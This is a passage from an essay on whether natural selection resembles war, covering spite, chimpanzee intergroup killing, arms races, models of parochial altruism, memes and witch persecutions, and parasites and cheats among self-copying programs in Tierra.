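Even then, some conflict remains. *The first major transition* (2026) says that the rise of a new collective only partly suppresses selection among its parts, with driving genes such as the mouse's t-haplotype as an example. Transmissible cancers are a more extreme example. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have spread from one animal to another, outlived their original hosts and evolved as independent lineages.

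Biologists disagree about whether human societies are going through such a transition. The collection that Carmel and colleagues introduce includes several arguments that they are, but ends with Daniel McShea's four reasons to think they are not. Rainey considers whether people and AI systems could one day form joint individuals, which would require the partnership itself to reproduce and pass on its traits. If AI systems formed independent lineages, Rainey expects that conflicts of interest might require policing, sanctions or partner choice, as they do between biological partners.

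A larger individual may still compete with others of its kind, whatever its parts are, and cooperation within groups can help them wage war on each other. The table lists what each mechanism needs to produce cooperation.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Does the requirement depend on biology? |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Help reaches relatives, and rb > c | Partly. Reproduction creates relatives, but other kinds of copying can create the same correlation |
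| Other assortment | Carriers of the trait meet or recognise each other more often than chance predicts | No. Programs have evolved ways to recognise their own kind |
| Selection between groups | Groups with more altruists grow faster, by enough to outweigh altruists' losses within groups | No, but groups must keep differing in their share of altruists |
| Direct reciprocity | The same players are likely to meet again and respond to past behaviour | No, but players need some memory of each other |
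| Indirect reciprocity | Others know enough about reputations that qb > c | No, but players need reliable records or communication |
| Partner choice | Helpers attract better partners, and leaving a bad partner is cheap | No |
| Punishment | Defectors lose more than cooperation would cost, and punishers have a reason to bear the expense | No |
| Suppression of competition inside the group | Parts can leave copies only, or almost only, through the whole | No, although the established cases are biological |

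## Whether natural selection resembles war

The variants in a population have shares that always add up to 100%, so when one variant's share rises, the combined share of the others falls by the same amount. This is true whether altruists or bullies are spreading. Anyone who thinks of evolution as a war can therefore describe every variant's success as a defeat for the others.

A variant can lose share without falling in number, like the slower-growing of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in plentiful broth. But most habitats eventually fill up. Suppose one has room for only 200 individuals and starts with 100 each of variants A and B. If A outbreeds B by three to two, the next generation has 120 As and 80 Bs, so B's numbers fall as A's rise. Even then, these figures don't show what caused B's decline, and the pessimistic argument holds only if the cause was a disposition to take from rivals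 or harm them.

### Darwin's "war of nature"

Darwin explained in *The Origin of Species* (1859) that every species would soon fill the earth if nothing checked its growth. Even one pair of elephants, which he took to be the slowest breeders, could have fifteen million living descendants after five centuries. Since this doesn't happen, many offspring must die early. Darwin cleared a patch of ground three feet by two and marked the weed seedlings as they came up. Of 357 seedlings, 295 died, mostly because slugs and insects ate them.

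Darwin ended his chapter on the struggle for existence by calling it "the war of nature". But he warned that he used "struggle" in a "large and metaphorical sense", which included the dependence of one organism on another. Two hungry dogs literally struggle over food, but mistletoe struggles with other fruit-bearing plants only metaphorically, by attracting birds to eat its berries and spread its seeds.

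T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, was less careful. In an 1888 essay, "The Struggle for Existence in Human Society", he compared the animal world to "a gladiator's show" and described the life of early humans as "a continual free fight", though he thought civilised people should resist this process, not imitate it. The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin replied in articles that became *Mutual Aid* (1902). He had looked for a "bitter struggle for the means of existence" within species in Siberia and Manchuria but did not find it. He saw animals struggling against snow and cold, and often helping one another.

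Kropotkin's evidence came from harsh, thinly populated country, where Darwin would have expected it. Darwin wrote that the struggle is usually most severe between members of the same species, because they need the same food and places, but that in the Arctic and in deserts it is almost entirely with the elements.

### Four kinds of competition

The word "competition" covers several processes, and only some of them involve any hostility.

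| Kind of competition | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using up a shared resource | Each individual takes what it can, and others find less | Plants drawing water from the same soil |
| Contesting a resource | Rivals confront each other, and one keeps the other out | A robin driving an intruder off its territory |
| Harming a rival | One individual directly reduces another's survival or reproduction | A bacterium poisoning its neighbours |
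| Organised fighting | Members of one group attack another group together | A chimpanzee raid |

A variant can also win without any of these. Darwin observed that if a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and resows the mixed seed each year, the most fertile or best suited will supplant the others. Suppose variety A yields 10% more seed than variety B and they start level. A makes up 87% of the crop after 20 years and 99% after 50. The percentages are the same if the farmer grows the varieties in fields miles apart and each year divides the land in proportion to the seed harvested. B then dwindles without ever sharing soil, water or sunlight with A, because the farmer has limited land and A yields more seed.

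### When harming a rival pays

If only relative success matters, pulling others down might seem as good as getting ahead. Suppose each of N individuals would have a fitness of 1, and one of them pays a cost c to reduce another's fitness by d. The attacker is left with 1 − c, and its N − 1 rivals average 1 − d/(N − 1). The attacker beats their average only if

c < d/(N − 1)

When the victim loses 0.4, the attacker can lose up to 0.2 in a population of three without falling behind the average of the others, but only up to 0.0004 in a population of 1,001.

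When one individual harms a rival, bystanders share the benefit. In a population of three, an attacker that gives up 0.1 has a fitness of 0.9, its victim has 0.6 and the bystander still has 1. If there is room for exactly three offspring, the attacker has 1.08 on average, the victim 0.72 and the bystander 1.20. The attacker does better than the 1 it would have had without attacking, but the bystander gains more and gives up nothing. In a population of 1,001, almost all the benefit of harming a random rival goes to the 999 bystanders, and the attacker ends up with about 0.90.

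W. D. Hamilton, who devised the rule for helping relatives, also considered spite, behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient. He suggested measuring relatedness against the average of the population, including the actor. Because the actor is fully related to itself, its relatedness to everyone else is slightly below this average and comes to −1/(N − 1). Putting this value into Hamilton's rule gives the inequality above. Several biologists concluded that selection could favour indiscriminate spite in small populations.

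In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) accept the calculation but call the behaviour selfish rather than spiteful. They count offspring that survive to adulthood, and by that measure the attacker with 1.08 has gained. They also classify as selfish the defence of "super-territories", which are larger than an animal needs and which other biologists had explained as spite. In their model, selection favours a territory size inversely proportional to population size. A large territory benefits its owner because the owner's offspring face less competition, and the owner's share of that benefit shrinks as the population grows.

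In their analysis, real spite has to target individuals less related to the actor than the bystanders are. Suppose a group of fixed size contains an attacker's full siblings and an unrelated stranger. The attack reduces the attacker's surviving offspring by 0.3 and the stranger's by 0.4, and the siblings' offspring fill the 0.7 vacant places. Each sibling has a one in two chance of sharing a given gene with the attacker, so their gain counts for 0.35, which exceeds the attacker's loss. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, describe another route, in which acts that harm both actor and target emerge as individuals' behaviour and networks of interaction change together.

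Selection favors harming rivals more easily when competition is local. N is the number of individuals that compete for the same places, so it can be three even in a species of billions. Selection can also favor harm in a large population if the attacker gains something by it. If a prize adds g to the attacker's fitness, the condition becomes c < g + d/(N − 1). In a population of 1,001, selection favors an attack that wins a prize worth 0.3 as long as c is below 0.3004, and the prize accounts for nearly all of that limit. The Hawk–Dove game describes contests of this kind.

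### Toxins, fig wasps and chimpanzees

Bacteria that release toxins depend on local competition. In the three-way contest between strains of *E. coli*, toxin producers survived on undisturbed plates but not in shaken flasks. On a plate, a producer's neighbours are mostly its immune relatives, which take the food its victims leave. In many strains the cell must burst to release its toxin, so it dies and only its relatives gain, which is spite in Hamilton's sense. The effect may also depend on the victims. A model in *Spite versus cheats*, a study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, predicts that spiteful invaders, when locally common, have a greater advantage against cheats, which contribute less than others to a public good.

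In some species of fig wasp, wingless males with large jaws spend their whole lives inside one fig and fight, often to the death, over the females there. Their rivals may include their brothers. In 2001 Stuart West and colleagues compared species and found that males fought no less where they were more closely related, but fought less where they had more opportunities to mate. The model by Patel and colleagues may explain why relatedness made no difference. If all the males in a fig are equally related, sparing one brother only leaves more competition for the others.

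Chimpanzee raids look more like war, because several males from one community attack members of another together. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities. They counted 152 killings: 58 observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, the victim came from another community, although chimpanzees rarely meet their neighbours. In raids where observers knew the numbers on both sides, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one, which means they attacked when c in the inequality was low.

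Some anthropologists had blamed the violence on people feeding chimpanzees or disturbing their forests. Wilson and colleagues found 6.8 times as much support for a statistical model based on the number of adult males and population density as for one based on human disturbance. No killings occurred at the most disturbed site. Prosocial World published the objection that the study lumped observed, inferred and suspected killings together. The main analyses left out the suspected cases, but the objection has some merit, because when Wilson and colleagues included them, only the number of males remained clearly associated with killing.

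Later evidence also complicates that association. According to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, a community in Gabon with only seven or eight adult males killed about 0.8 neighbours a year. Among long-studied communities, only the much larger Ngogo community in Uganda had a higher rate, at 1.38. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings were rare in the Taï forest even when its chimpanzee population was denser than it is now. Plentiful, predictable food may let chimpanzees travel in larger parties, so attackers seldom find a victim alone.

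Ngogo provides the best evidence that such killing can benefit the attackers. Between 1998 and 2008 its members killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them to the northeast, and in 2009 they took over 6.4 square kilometres of land there. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before and after this 22% expansion. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Because the study followed only one community, something else may have contributed, but fruit had not become more abundant. Extra food from the new land and the removal of neighbours that kill infants could both explain the result.

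Even if killing benefited the Ngogo chimpanzees, that would not show that chimpanzees have an urge to kill. Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"* accepts that chimpanzees may kill when competition for resources is intense, but rejects the stronger claim that they have an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever the risk is small. Data on births and territory sizes cannot show which view is right, because a flexible response to scarcity and a standing urge to kill could produce the same gains. Killing can also vary widely between closely related species. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing among bonobos, the chimpanzees' closest relatives, in a combined 92 years of observation at four communities.

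### How often mammals kill their own kind

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. Animals killed members of their own species in about 40% of the species studied, but these killings accounted for only 0.3% of deaths on average. The rate was higher in species that live in groups or defend territories. From humans' position in the mammal family tree, Gómez and colleagues predicted that other people would have caused about 2% of deaths among the earliest humans. That is about six times the mammalian average, as Pagel noted in *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, but close to what one would expect of a great ape.

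Gómez and colleagues found a similar rate in the remains of prehistoric bands and tribes. Rates in later societies varied widely, with higher rates in chiefdoms and lower ones in modern states, so inheritance did not fix how often people killed one another.

The 2% figure combines very different events. Besides fights and raids, the data on other mammals included infanticide, cannibalism, accidental injuries and mothers abandoning their young. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham told National Geographic that other primates that kill their own kind mostly kill infants, whereas people, like only a few other mammals, often kill adults. In *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (2021), Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías reported killings of adults in over 350 species, but a species can be on that list even if it rarely kills. *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016), a critique by the anthropologist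 Agustín Fuentes, adds that the human data left out many archaeological sites.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, examined different kinds of aggression separately in 100 types of wild primate. They found infanticide in 65% of them, killing of adults from other groups in 22% and killing of adults within the group in 19%. Primates that do one kind of killing are somewhat more likely to do another, but those that often threaten, chase or lightly bite each other are not noticeably more likely to kill. This is a problem for the premise that selection produces competitive dispositions, because there seems to be no single trait of aggressiveness for selection to increase.

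### Arms races

Darwin noted that the structure of every organism is related to that of its competitors, predators and prey. The tiger's claws help it catch animals, and the claws of the parasite in its fur help the parasite hold on to the tiger. An evolutionary arms race occurs when an improvement in one species changes what selection favours in another, which in turn changes what selection favours in the first.

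In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record of many groups, old lineages were about as likely to die out as young ones. He suggested that species do not become safer as they adapt, because the species around them are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Van Valen viewed competition as zero-sum, meaning that any gain by one species is an equal loss to the others combined.

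Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that evolutionary arms races are often lopsided. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one dies, so selection may act more strongly on escaping than on catching. They called this the life–dinner principle. Rivals can also race without attacking each other. Trees in a forest grow tall because a short tree would be in the shade. If they were all half the height, they would get the same light for less wood, but a taller mutant would then do better than its neighbours.

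In a human arms race, each state tries to defeat the other. A gene that makes rabbits faster, however, spreads if its carriers escape foxes more often than other rabbits do, even if the foxes then eat more of the slow ones and catch as many rabbits as before. It displaces its alternative in other rabbits. Foxes and rabbits are therefore not two sides in the military sense, because individuals of each species compete with their own kind.

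### A model in which altruism and war evolve together

Organised fighting is hard to explain because a fighter risks its life for benefits that the whole group shares. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders evolved together in early humans. In their model, individuals are either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them ("parochial"). They inherit the two traits separately, and only parochial altruists fight.

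The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 adults. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shares, so it gets back less than a tenth of what it gives up. Tolerant individuals gain from peaceful contact with tolerant members of another group. Selection within each group therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

In each generation, every group meets another. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant.

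1. The meeting is hostile unless tolerance prevails in both groups, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6. The chance of hostility is therefore 76%.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference in the share of fighters, here 20%. Evenly matched groups avoid war.
3. If there is a war, the stronger group has a 60% chance of winning. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. On average, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the survivors in the losing group die too.
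5. The winners' offspring take the places of the dead.

Choi and Bowles started the simulations with no altruists and no parochials and ran them for 50,000 generations, according to their published step-by-step description, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, about two thirds of individuals were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful one, these figures were 4% and 24%, and most individuals were tolerant but not altruistic. Neither altruism nor parochialism could do well without the other. Fighters did worse than others in their own group, but groups with many fighters replaced groups with few.

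The warlike condition did not require extreme violence. War killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate estimated for early humans from archaeology and studies of recent hunter-gatherers. Larger groups or more migration reduced the differences between groups, which made fighters rarer.

This is where selection most resembles war, and it makes war a cause of kindness as well as hostility. But the same population under the same rules could also stay peaceful for long periods, and could switch between war and peace in fewer than 200 generations. Choi and Bowles also stress that nobody has found genes like the ones in their model, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers have similar rates of killing between groups,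 but that nobody can tell whether both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many organisms succeed by being useful to others. Darwin believed that only bumblebees could pollinate red clover, and that the clover would become very rare or vanish if the bees did. A clover variant that feeds bees more nectar may set more seed and displace other clover, while the bees also become more numerous. Although the shares of the clover variants still add up to 100%, Van Valen's zero-sum rule fails here because both species can gain.

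War also involves people who give orders and want something, such as land, security or revenge. Natural selection has no aims, although chimpanzees on a raid may have some. It also has no commander who could halt the spread of a lethal driving gene, as a general can call off a campaign that is heading for disaster.

People at war can also negotiate, whereas trees in a forest cannot agree to stay short, and Hawks and Doves cannot agree to stop fighting. Restraint evolves only if individuals that show it leave at least as many copies as those that don't, as when intruders give way to owners or retaliation harms attackers. Victory can end a war, but selection continues after one variant has displaced all its rivals, because its descendants compete with each other and new mutations produce differences among them.

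## Whether ideas are replicators and whose interests they serve

People learn from one another much of what they fight over, and also ways of keeping the peace. If selection acts on beliefs and customs, the pessimistic argument applies to them as well as to genes.

### What a meme is

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* to describe a unit of culture, such as a tune, phrase or belief, as a replicator. As the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains in *Gene and Meme*, he wanted to show that the logic of selection does not depend on genes. He also suggested that a cultural trait might have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself", rather than because it helped the people who had it.

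Blackmore and Daniel Dennett took up the idea in the 1990s. Blackmore treats memes as a second replicator alongside genes, and has argued that they drove the growth of the human brain. Dennett asks who benefits from any trait that looks designed, and counts the trait itself among the possible beneficiaries. He no longer hopes for a separate science of memes. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), he compares "meme" to "predator", a useful concept that has no science of its own.

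A tune meets Lewontin's three conditions easily. Singers change notes and words, people who learn a version usually sing something close to it, and some versions catch on. Recipes also vary, and good ones spread, but inheritance is looser because an experienced cook may alter a new recipe from the start. A religious doctrine is harder to assess. Two believers may recite the same creed but understand it differently, so believers can pass on the words faithfully without passing on the same meaning. The doctrine's fitness also depends on whether we count believers, recitations or printed copies, and it is unclear which we should count.

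Selection in Lewontin's sense can still act on all three. Whether they are replicators in Dawkins's sense depends on whether people learn them by copying.

### Copying or rebuilding

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without being a case of memetic inheritance. Aunger, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, lists Sperber's criteria for replication. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the source, and the information that makes them alike must come from the source. Contagious laughter meets only the first two criteria. One person's laugh sets off a similar laugh in another, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

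Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that much of culture spreads partly by people reconstructing ideas for themselves instead of copying them. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out what it means. When a lecturer misspells a word, a student may write it correctly in her notes, whereas a photocopier would reproduce the mistake.

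A culture can stay stable even when learners rebuild ideas instead of copying them. Children hear people call slightly different shades "red", but they settle on nearly the same typical red because their colour vision is alike. Their ideas of "crimson" and "indigo" differ more because colour vision constrains them less. Claidière and colleagues call a point on which learners converge an attractor. Morin (2016) adds in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that people acquire culture largely through argument, communication and selective trust, which may not have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully.

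An idea can therefore be stable without being inherited. If the way people see leads all children to the same meaning of "red", whatever shades their parents pointed to, then children resemble their own parents no more than anyone else's, and selection has no inherited differences to act on.

### How ideas could adapt without accurate copying

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that learners rebuild ideas inaccurately, and used three models to work out the consequences.

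One model concerns beliefs about the Moon, on a scale from 0 (it is a being with moods and aims) to 1 (it is a big rock). Mixed beliefs are awkward to hold, so someone who learns from a person with a mixed belief tends to infer something closer to one end. The two ends are therefore attractors. Learners also pay slightly more attention to people with higher values, perhaps because those people are more successful. In simulations of 200 people, nearly everyone soon moved close to one end or the other. After that, the slight bias in whom people learned from determined which belief spread, much as the replicator equation predicts. This result requires at least two attractors, because with only one, as for "red", everyone converges and no variation is left for selection to act on.

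Another model shows how a population can preserve an idea that individuals often get wrong. Suppose there are two beliefs, A and B, and an observer has a 20% chance of misjudging which one a person holds. If everyone starts with A and each learner copies one person, A's share falls to 80%, 68% and 61% over three generations and approaches 50%. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems more common, choosing at random if there is a tie, most of the errors cancel out. A's share then falls only to 98% in the first generation and levels off at about 97%. But if learners observe only three people, following the majority just slows the fall towards 50%.

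In the remaining model, nobody ever makes an exact copy. A group of N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person, for example at making arrows. A typical attempt falls short by an amount α, but attempts vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners may surpass the person they imitate. The group's average skill changes in each round by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If a typical attempt falls short by 4 units and the spread is 1, a group of 100 gains about 1.2 units a round, while a group of 20 loses about 0.4. The group needs at least 31 learners to improve. Varied mistakes help, because some of them turn out to be improvements. Henrich has used this model to argue that a sudden drop in population led Tasmanians to lose technologies over the past 8,000 years.

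These models show that selection among ideas doesn't require replicators, just as Godfrey-Smith argued for selection in general. They don't show that selection explains most of culture. The arrow model assumes that learners can tell who is best, which is easier with arrows than with doctrines. Henrich and Boyd don't expect steady improvement where learners make large, similar errors, as they may with some religious beliefs.

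Claidière and colleagues later described selection as a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, say that the dispute has caused much misunderstanding. Both sides can accept that people partly preserve and partly rebuild what they learn. How much they do of each is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a tune and a doctrine.

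### Chain letters and Facebook posts

Researchers can measure this balance most easily in written messages that ask readers to copy them. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, studied 33 versions of a chain letter collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised benefits to people who passed it on and threatened those who did not. Recipients apparently photocopied it until it was hard to read, and then someone retyped it and introduced changes.

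Bennett and colleagues built a family tree of the letters by compressing them with a computer program, both separately and in pairs. Two letters that share a lot of text take up less space when compressed together than separately, and the saving shows how closely related they are. In the tree, letters with the same distinctive features were nearly always on the same branch.

The parts the letter needed to spread did not change, but unfamiliar names changed a lot. The 33 letters had 25 different names for the supposed original author. One letter combined features of separate branches, probably because its typist had two versions.

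In most early versions of the chain letter, a general "lost his life", and the story continues with what happened "before his death". In later versions he "lost his wife", and "before his death" became "before her death". Somebody presumably changed the pronoun to restore the sense. Aunger accepts that photocopying a chain letter meets Sperber's criteria for replication, but this correction is an example of the rebuilding that Claidière and colleagues describe.

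Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, had far more data, with over 460 million copies of 4,087 memes on Facebook, mostly from 2009 to 2011. The site had no "share" button for these posts, so users copied and pasted the text, sometimes with changes. One post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it too. Its most popular version had over 470,000 copies. Across all versions, 89% of copies were exact. At that accuracy, according to the error threshold, a favoured version could persist if it spread about 12% faster than the rest.

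Most versions, however, seem to have had no such advantage. Adamic and colleagues largely reproduced the uneven popularity of variants with a model called the Yule process, in which every existing copy is equally likely to be the source of the next one. When copying errors are rare, this model predicts about ten times as many variants with at least 1,000 copies as with at least 10,000. The observed distributions for 121 of the 123 largest memes had this general form. A variant can therefore become far more popular than others through an early start and luck.

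Some wording did help variants spread. Those containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.8 times as many copies as other variants of the same meme. In 144 memes, someone added a challenge like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will". Variants with this wording averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for variants overall. In most of these memes, the person who introduced the challenge had used it before or had a friend who had.

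The health-care post also changed to suit different readers. A version that blamed government involvement for deaths spread mainly among conservatives, and others were jokes about beer or zombies. Of the people who posted a version that was not about health care, 93% had a friend who had already posted one that was. The original may therefore have helped its parodies spread instead of crowding them out.

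Nearly all these Facebook posts contained instructions to copy them, so people probably copied them more exactly than they copy most ideas. Adamic said in the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers find Facebook memes can evolve like genes* that the researchers "can't claim that memes evolve exactly like genes". The successful phrases affected readers rather than other posts, through requests, appeals to loyalty or a dare.

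### Ideas that pass through language models

Language models now pass on ideas too. Researchers can study this with transmission chains, the laboratory version of the game of telephone that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses these chains to examine how people and AI agents should divide the work of writing.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), texts went through 100 rounds of AI retelling, and people read either the original or the result. Readers found the retold texts more polished and credible, although those texts had lost factual information, variety of viewpoint and emotional force. Random errors are unlikely to make prose more polished, so the models seem to have pulled the texts towards attractors of their own. If people also prefer to share polished writing, selection will reinforce the change while accuracy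 falls.

*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) treats people and language models as one mixed population. It notes that language models could make people's choice of words more uniform by amplifying common choices, or more varied by introducing new ones. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies how populations of neural networks develop shared conventions as their members interact. In many earlier models, a single network taught its successor instead. Among people, too, it matters whether ideas pass mainly from parent to child or between members of a wider population.

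### When a successful idea harms its host

A meme's host is the person who holds it and may pass it on. Suppose that in a population of constant size, adults raise an average of one child each, and that a rare belief changes this number to w for its hosts. A host's child adopts the belief with probability t, and each host also converts h people outside the family. The belief spreads if

wt + h > 1

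If people learn the belief only from their parents, h is zero, and the belief can spread only if its hosts raise more children than average. For example, a belief that increases the number of children by 20% will spread if 90% of those children adopt it, since 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08. With the same 90% adoption, a belief that halves the number of children can spread only if each host also converts more than 0.55 outsiders on average.

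For celibacy, w is zero, so each celibate has to recruit more than one other person. A celibate order can do this by teaching other people's children. An idea that passes between strangers can therefore spread even if its hosts have fewer children because of it. But strangers may also adopt an idea because it is useful, as they do with a good recipe. And an idea that kills or isolates its hosts too quickly will reach few new ones.

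People can have fewer children without being worse off. A monk may value his way of life more than a family. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) apply the word "parasite" only to ideas that subvert people's own interests, and reject the view that every biologically maladaptive idea is one. Aunger points out that culture has overwhelmingly benefited the human species, apart from a few odd traits such as celibacy.

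The European witch persecutions are a better candidate for a harmful meme. People killed tens of thousands of supposed witches between about 1430 and 1750. *'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) describes how several older fears merged into one set of beliefs, in which witches made a pact with the Devil and flew to distant night-time gatherings called sabbats. Because witchcraft was considered an exceptional crime, judges could ignore the usual limits on torture.

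Together, these beliefs kept persecutions going. Torture produced confessions, and prisoners who confessed to attending a sabbat had to name the others they had seen there. Because witches were believed to fly, the people they named might live far away.

Around 1590, a witch panic in and around the German city of Trier led to hundreds of executions. In earlier trials, interrogators had usually accepted up to 20 names from each suspect, but here one suspect named 60. The victims included the president of the university, Dietrich Flade, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets, sermons and a bishop's handbook spread word of these trials and the beliefs behind them, and cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg later had similar persecutions. In the province of Holland, people imagined the sabbat as a modest local dance, if they believed in it at all, and persecutions rarely went beyond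 a few executions.

Hofhuis and Boudry infer that witchcraft beliefs that happened to cause large trials received more publicity and so spread further. Over many rounds, this would have produced beliefs that were very good at causing trials, even if nobody designed them to. Heinrich Kramer, who wrote a handbook in 1487 to promote witch-hunting, barely mentioned the witches' sabbat. Historians have suggested hidden beneficiaries, such as officials who wanted the victims' money or men who wanted to subdue women. But persecutors rarely received the property of the dead, about a quarter of the victims were men, and the large panics often devastated the communities where they occurred.

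The contrast between Trier and Holland supports this account, but the evidence is qualitative. Hofhuis and Boudry did not count variants of belief the way Adamic and colleagues counted posts. They reject chance as an explanation mainly because the beliefs fitted together so well to produce trials. The harm these beliefs did seems to have eventually limited their success, since the worst persecutions provoked resistance and later ones were usually milder.

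### Whether "selfish meme" adds anything

Mary Midgley, who had objected to talk of selfish genes, also objected to memes. She thought that understanding the witch-hunts, for example, required investigating people's motives, and that memes explained nothing. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan made a more general objection. Human minds make mistakes, but she saw no reason to suppose that they "systematically produce memes with purposes" different from those of our genes or our own psychology.

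Dennett replied with the example of the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The fluke understands nothing, yet selection has shaped it to exploit the ant, and Dennett argues that memes could evolve to exploit people just as mindlessly. Boudry and Hofhuis apply this reasoning only to certain systems of false belief, and reject the view that all culture is made up of selfish agents.

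Midgley was right, and Hofhuis and Boudry agree, that nobody can explain the witch trials without knowing what the persecutors feared. But fear alone does not explain why belief in large, distant sabbats became more common than belief in small, local ones, since people could have feared either. If Hofhuis and Boudry have the history right, the unequal spread of these variants does explain it. The word "selfish", which they call a metaphor, adds nothing to that explanation.

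Because a meme has no behaviour of its own, selection can favour it only for its effects on the people or machines that pass it on. Those effects may be aggressive, cooperative or neither. Witch beliefs spread partly by making people violent, but the violence was directed at other people, including believers such as Flade, rather than at rival beliefs. Henrich and others argue that some food taboos and rituals have spread because they help groups to stick together, which makes those groups more successful or leads others to imitate them. One of the Facebook memes was a request for mothers to post their children's birth weights.

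## What evolved among self-copying programs

Unlike a tune, a self-copying program can act directly on others of its kind. It can run another program's code, use up processor time the other needs or overwrite it. Since about 1990, researchers have put such programs, also called digital organisms, under selection to see which of these behaviors evolve. These experiments are the most direct test of whether replicators outside biology come to behave like living ones, because researchers know every rule of the programs' world and can change the rules one at a time. To interpret a result, we need to know what was copied, what varied, what was scarce and who defined fitness.

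### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in a virtual computer called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how the program and its copies competed for processor time and for space in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Variation came from random changes, including about one altered bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

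Ray decided what programs could do to each other, though he did not choose the winners. Each program could write only in its own part of the memory but could read and run any other program's code.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The ancestor used short patterns to mark where its parts began and ended. In one case, a single mutation turned the mark at the start of the copying routine into the mark for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine. These offspring could reproduce only near a complete program, because they ran its copying routine. This did the host no direct harm, but the parasites were shorter and so competed better when Tierra gave every program the same amount of processor time. When parasites became too common, many could not find a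 host and the reaper removed them. Hosts then recovered, and the two types rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around their resistance. Other programs exploited parasites that ran their code by taking over the parasites' processors and using them to copy themselves. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, notes that such a program could produce two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the stolen processor.

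These hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Then 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cooperation let them be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Eventually cheats with only 27 instructions settled between the cooperators and captured control as it passed.

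Parasitism, resistance, cooperation among relatives and cheating are familiar from biology, and Ray programmed none of them. But parasites could exist only because programs could run each other's code, and Ray studied these relationships in detail only in runs that favoured short programs. When he gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, they stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. In one run that favoured large programs, they exceeded 23,000 instructions.

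Two communities died out soon after their main programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suggested that their genomes had "melted". This fits Eigen's error threshold. With an average of one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions is copied perfectly 92% of the time, but one of 1,000 only 37%.

Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he added a parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite.

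### Rewards for computation in Avida

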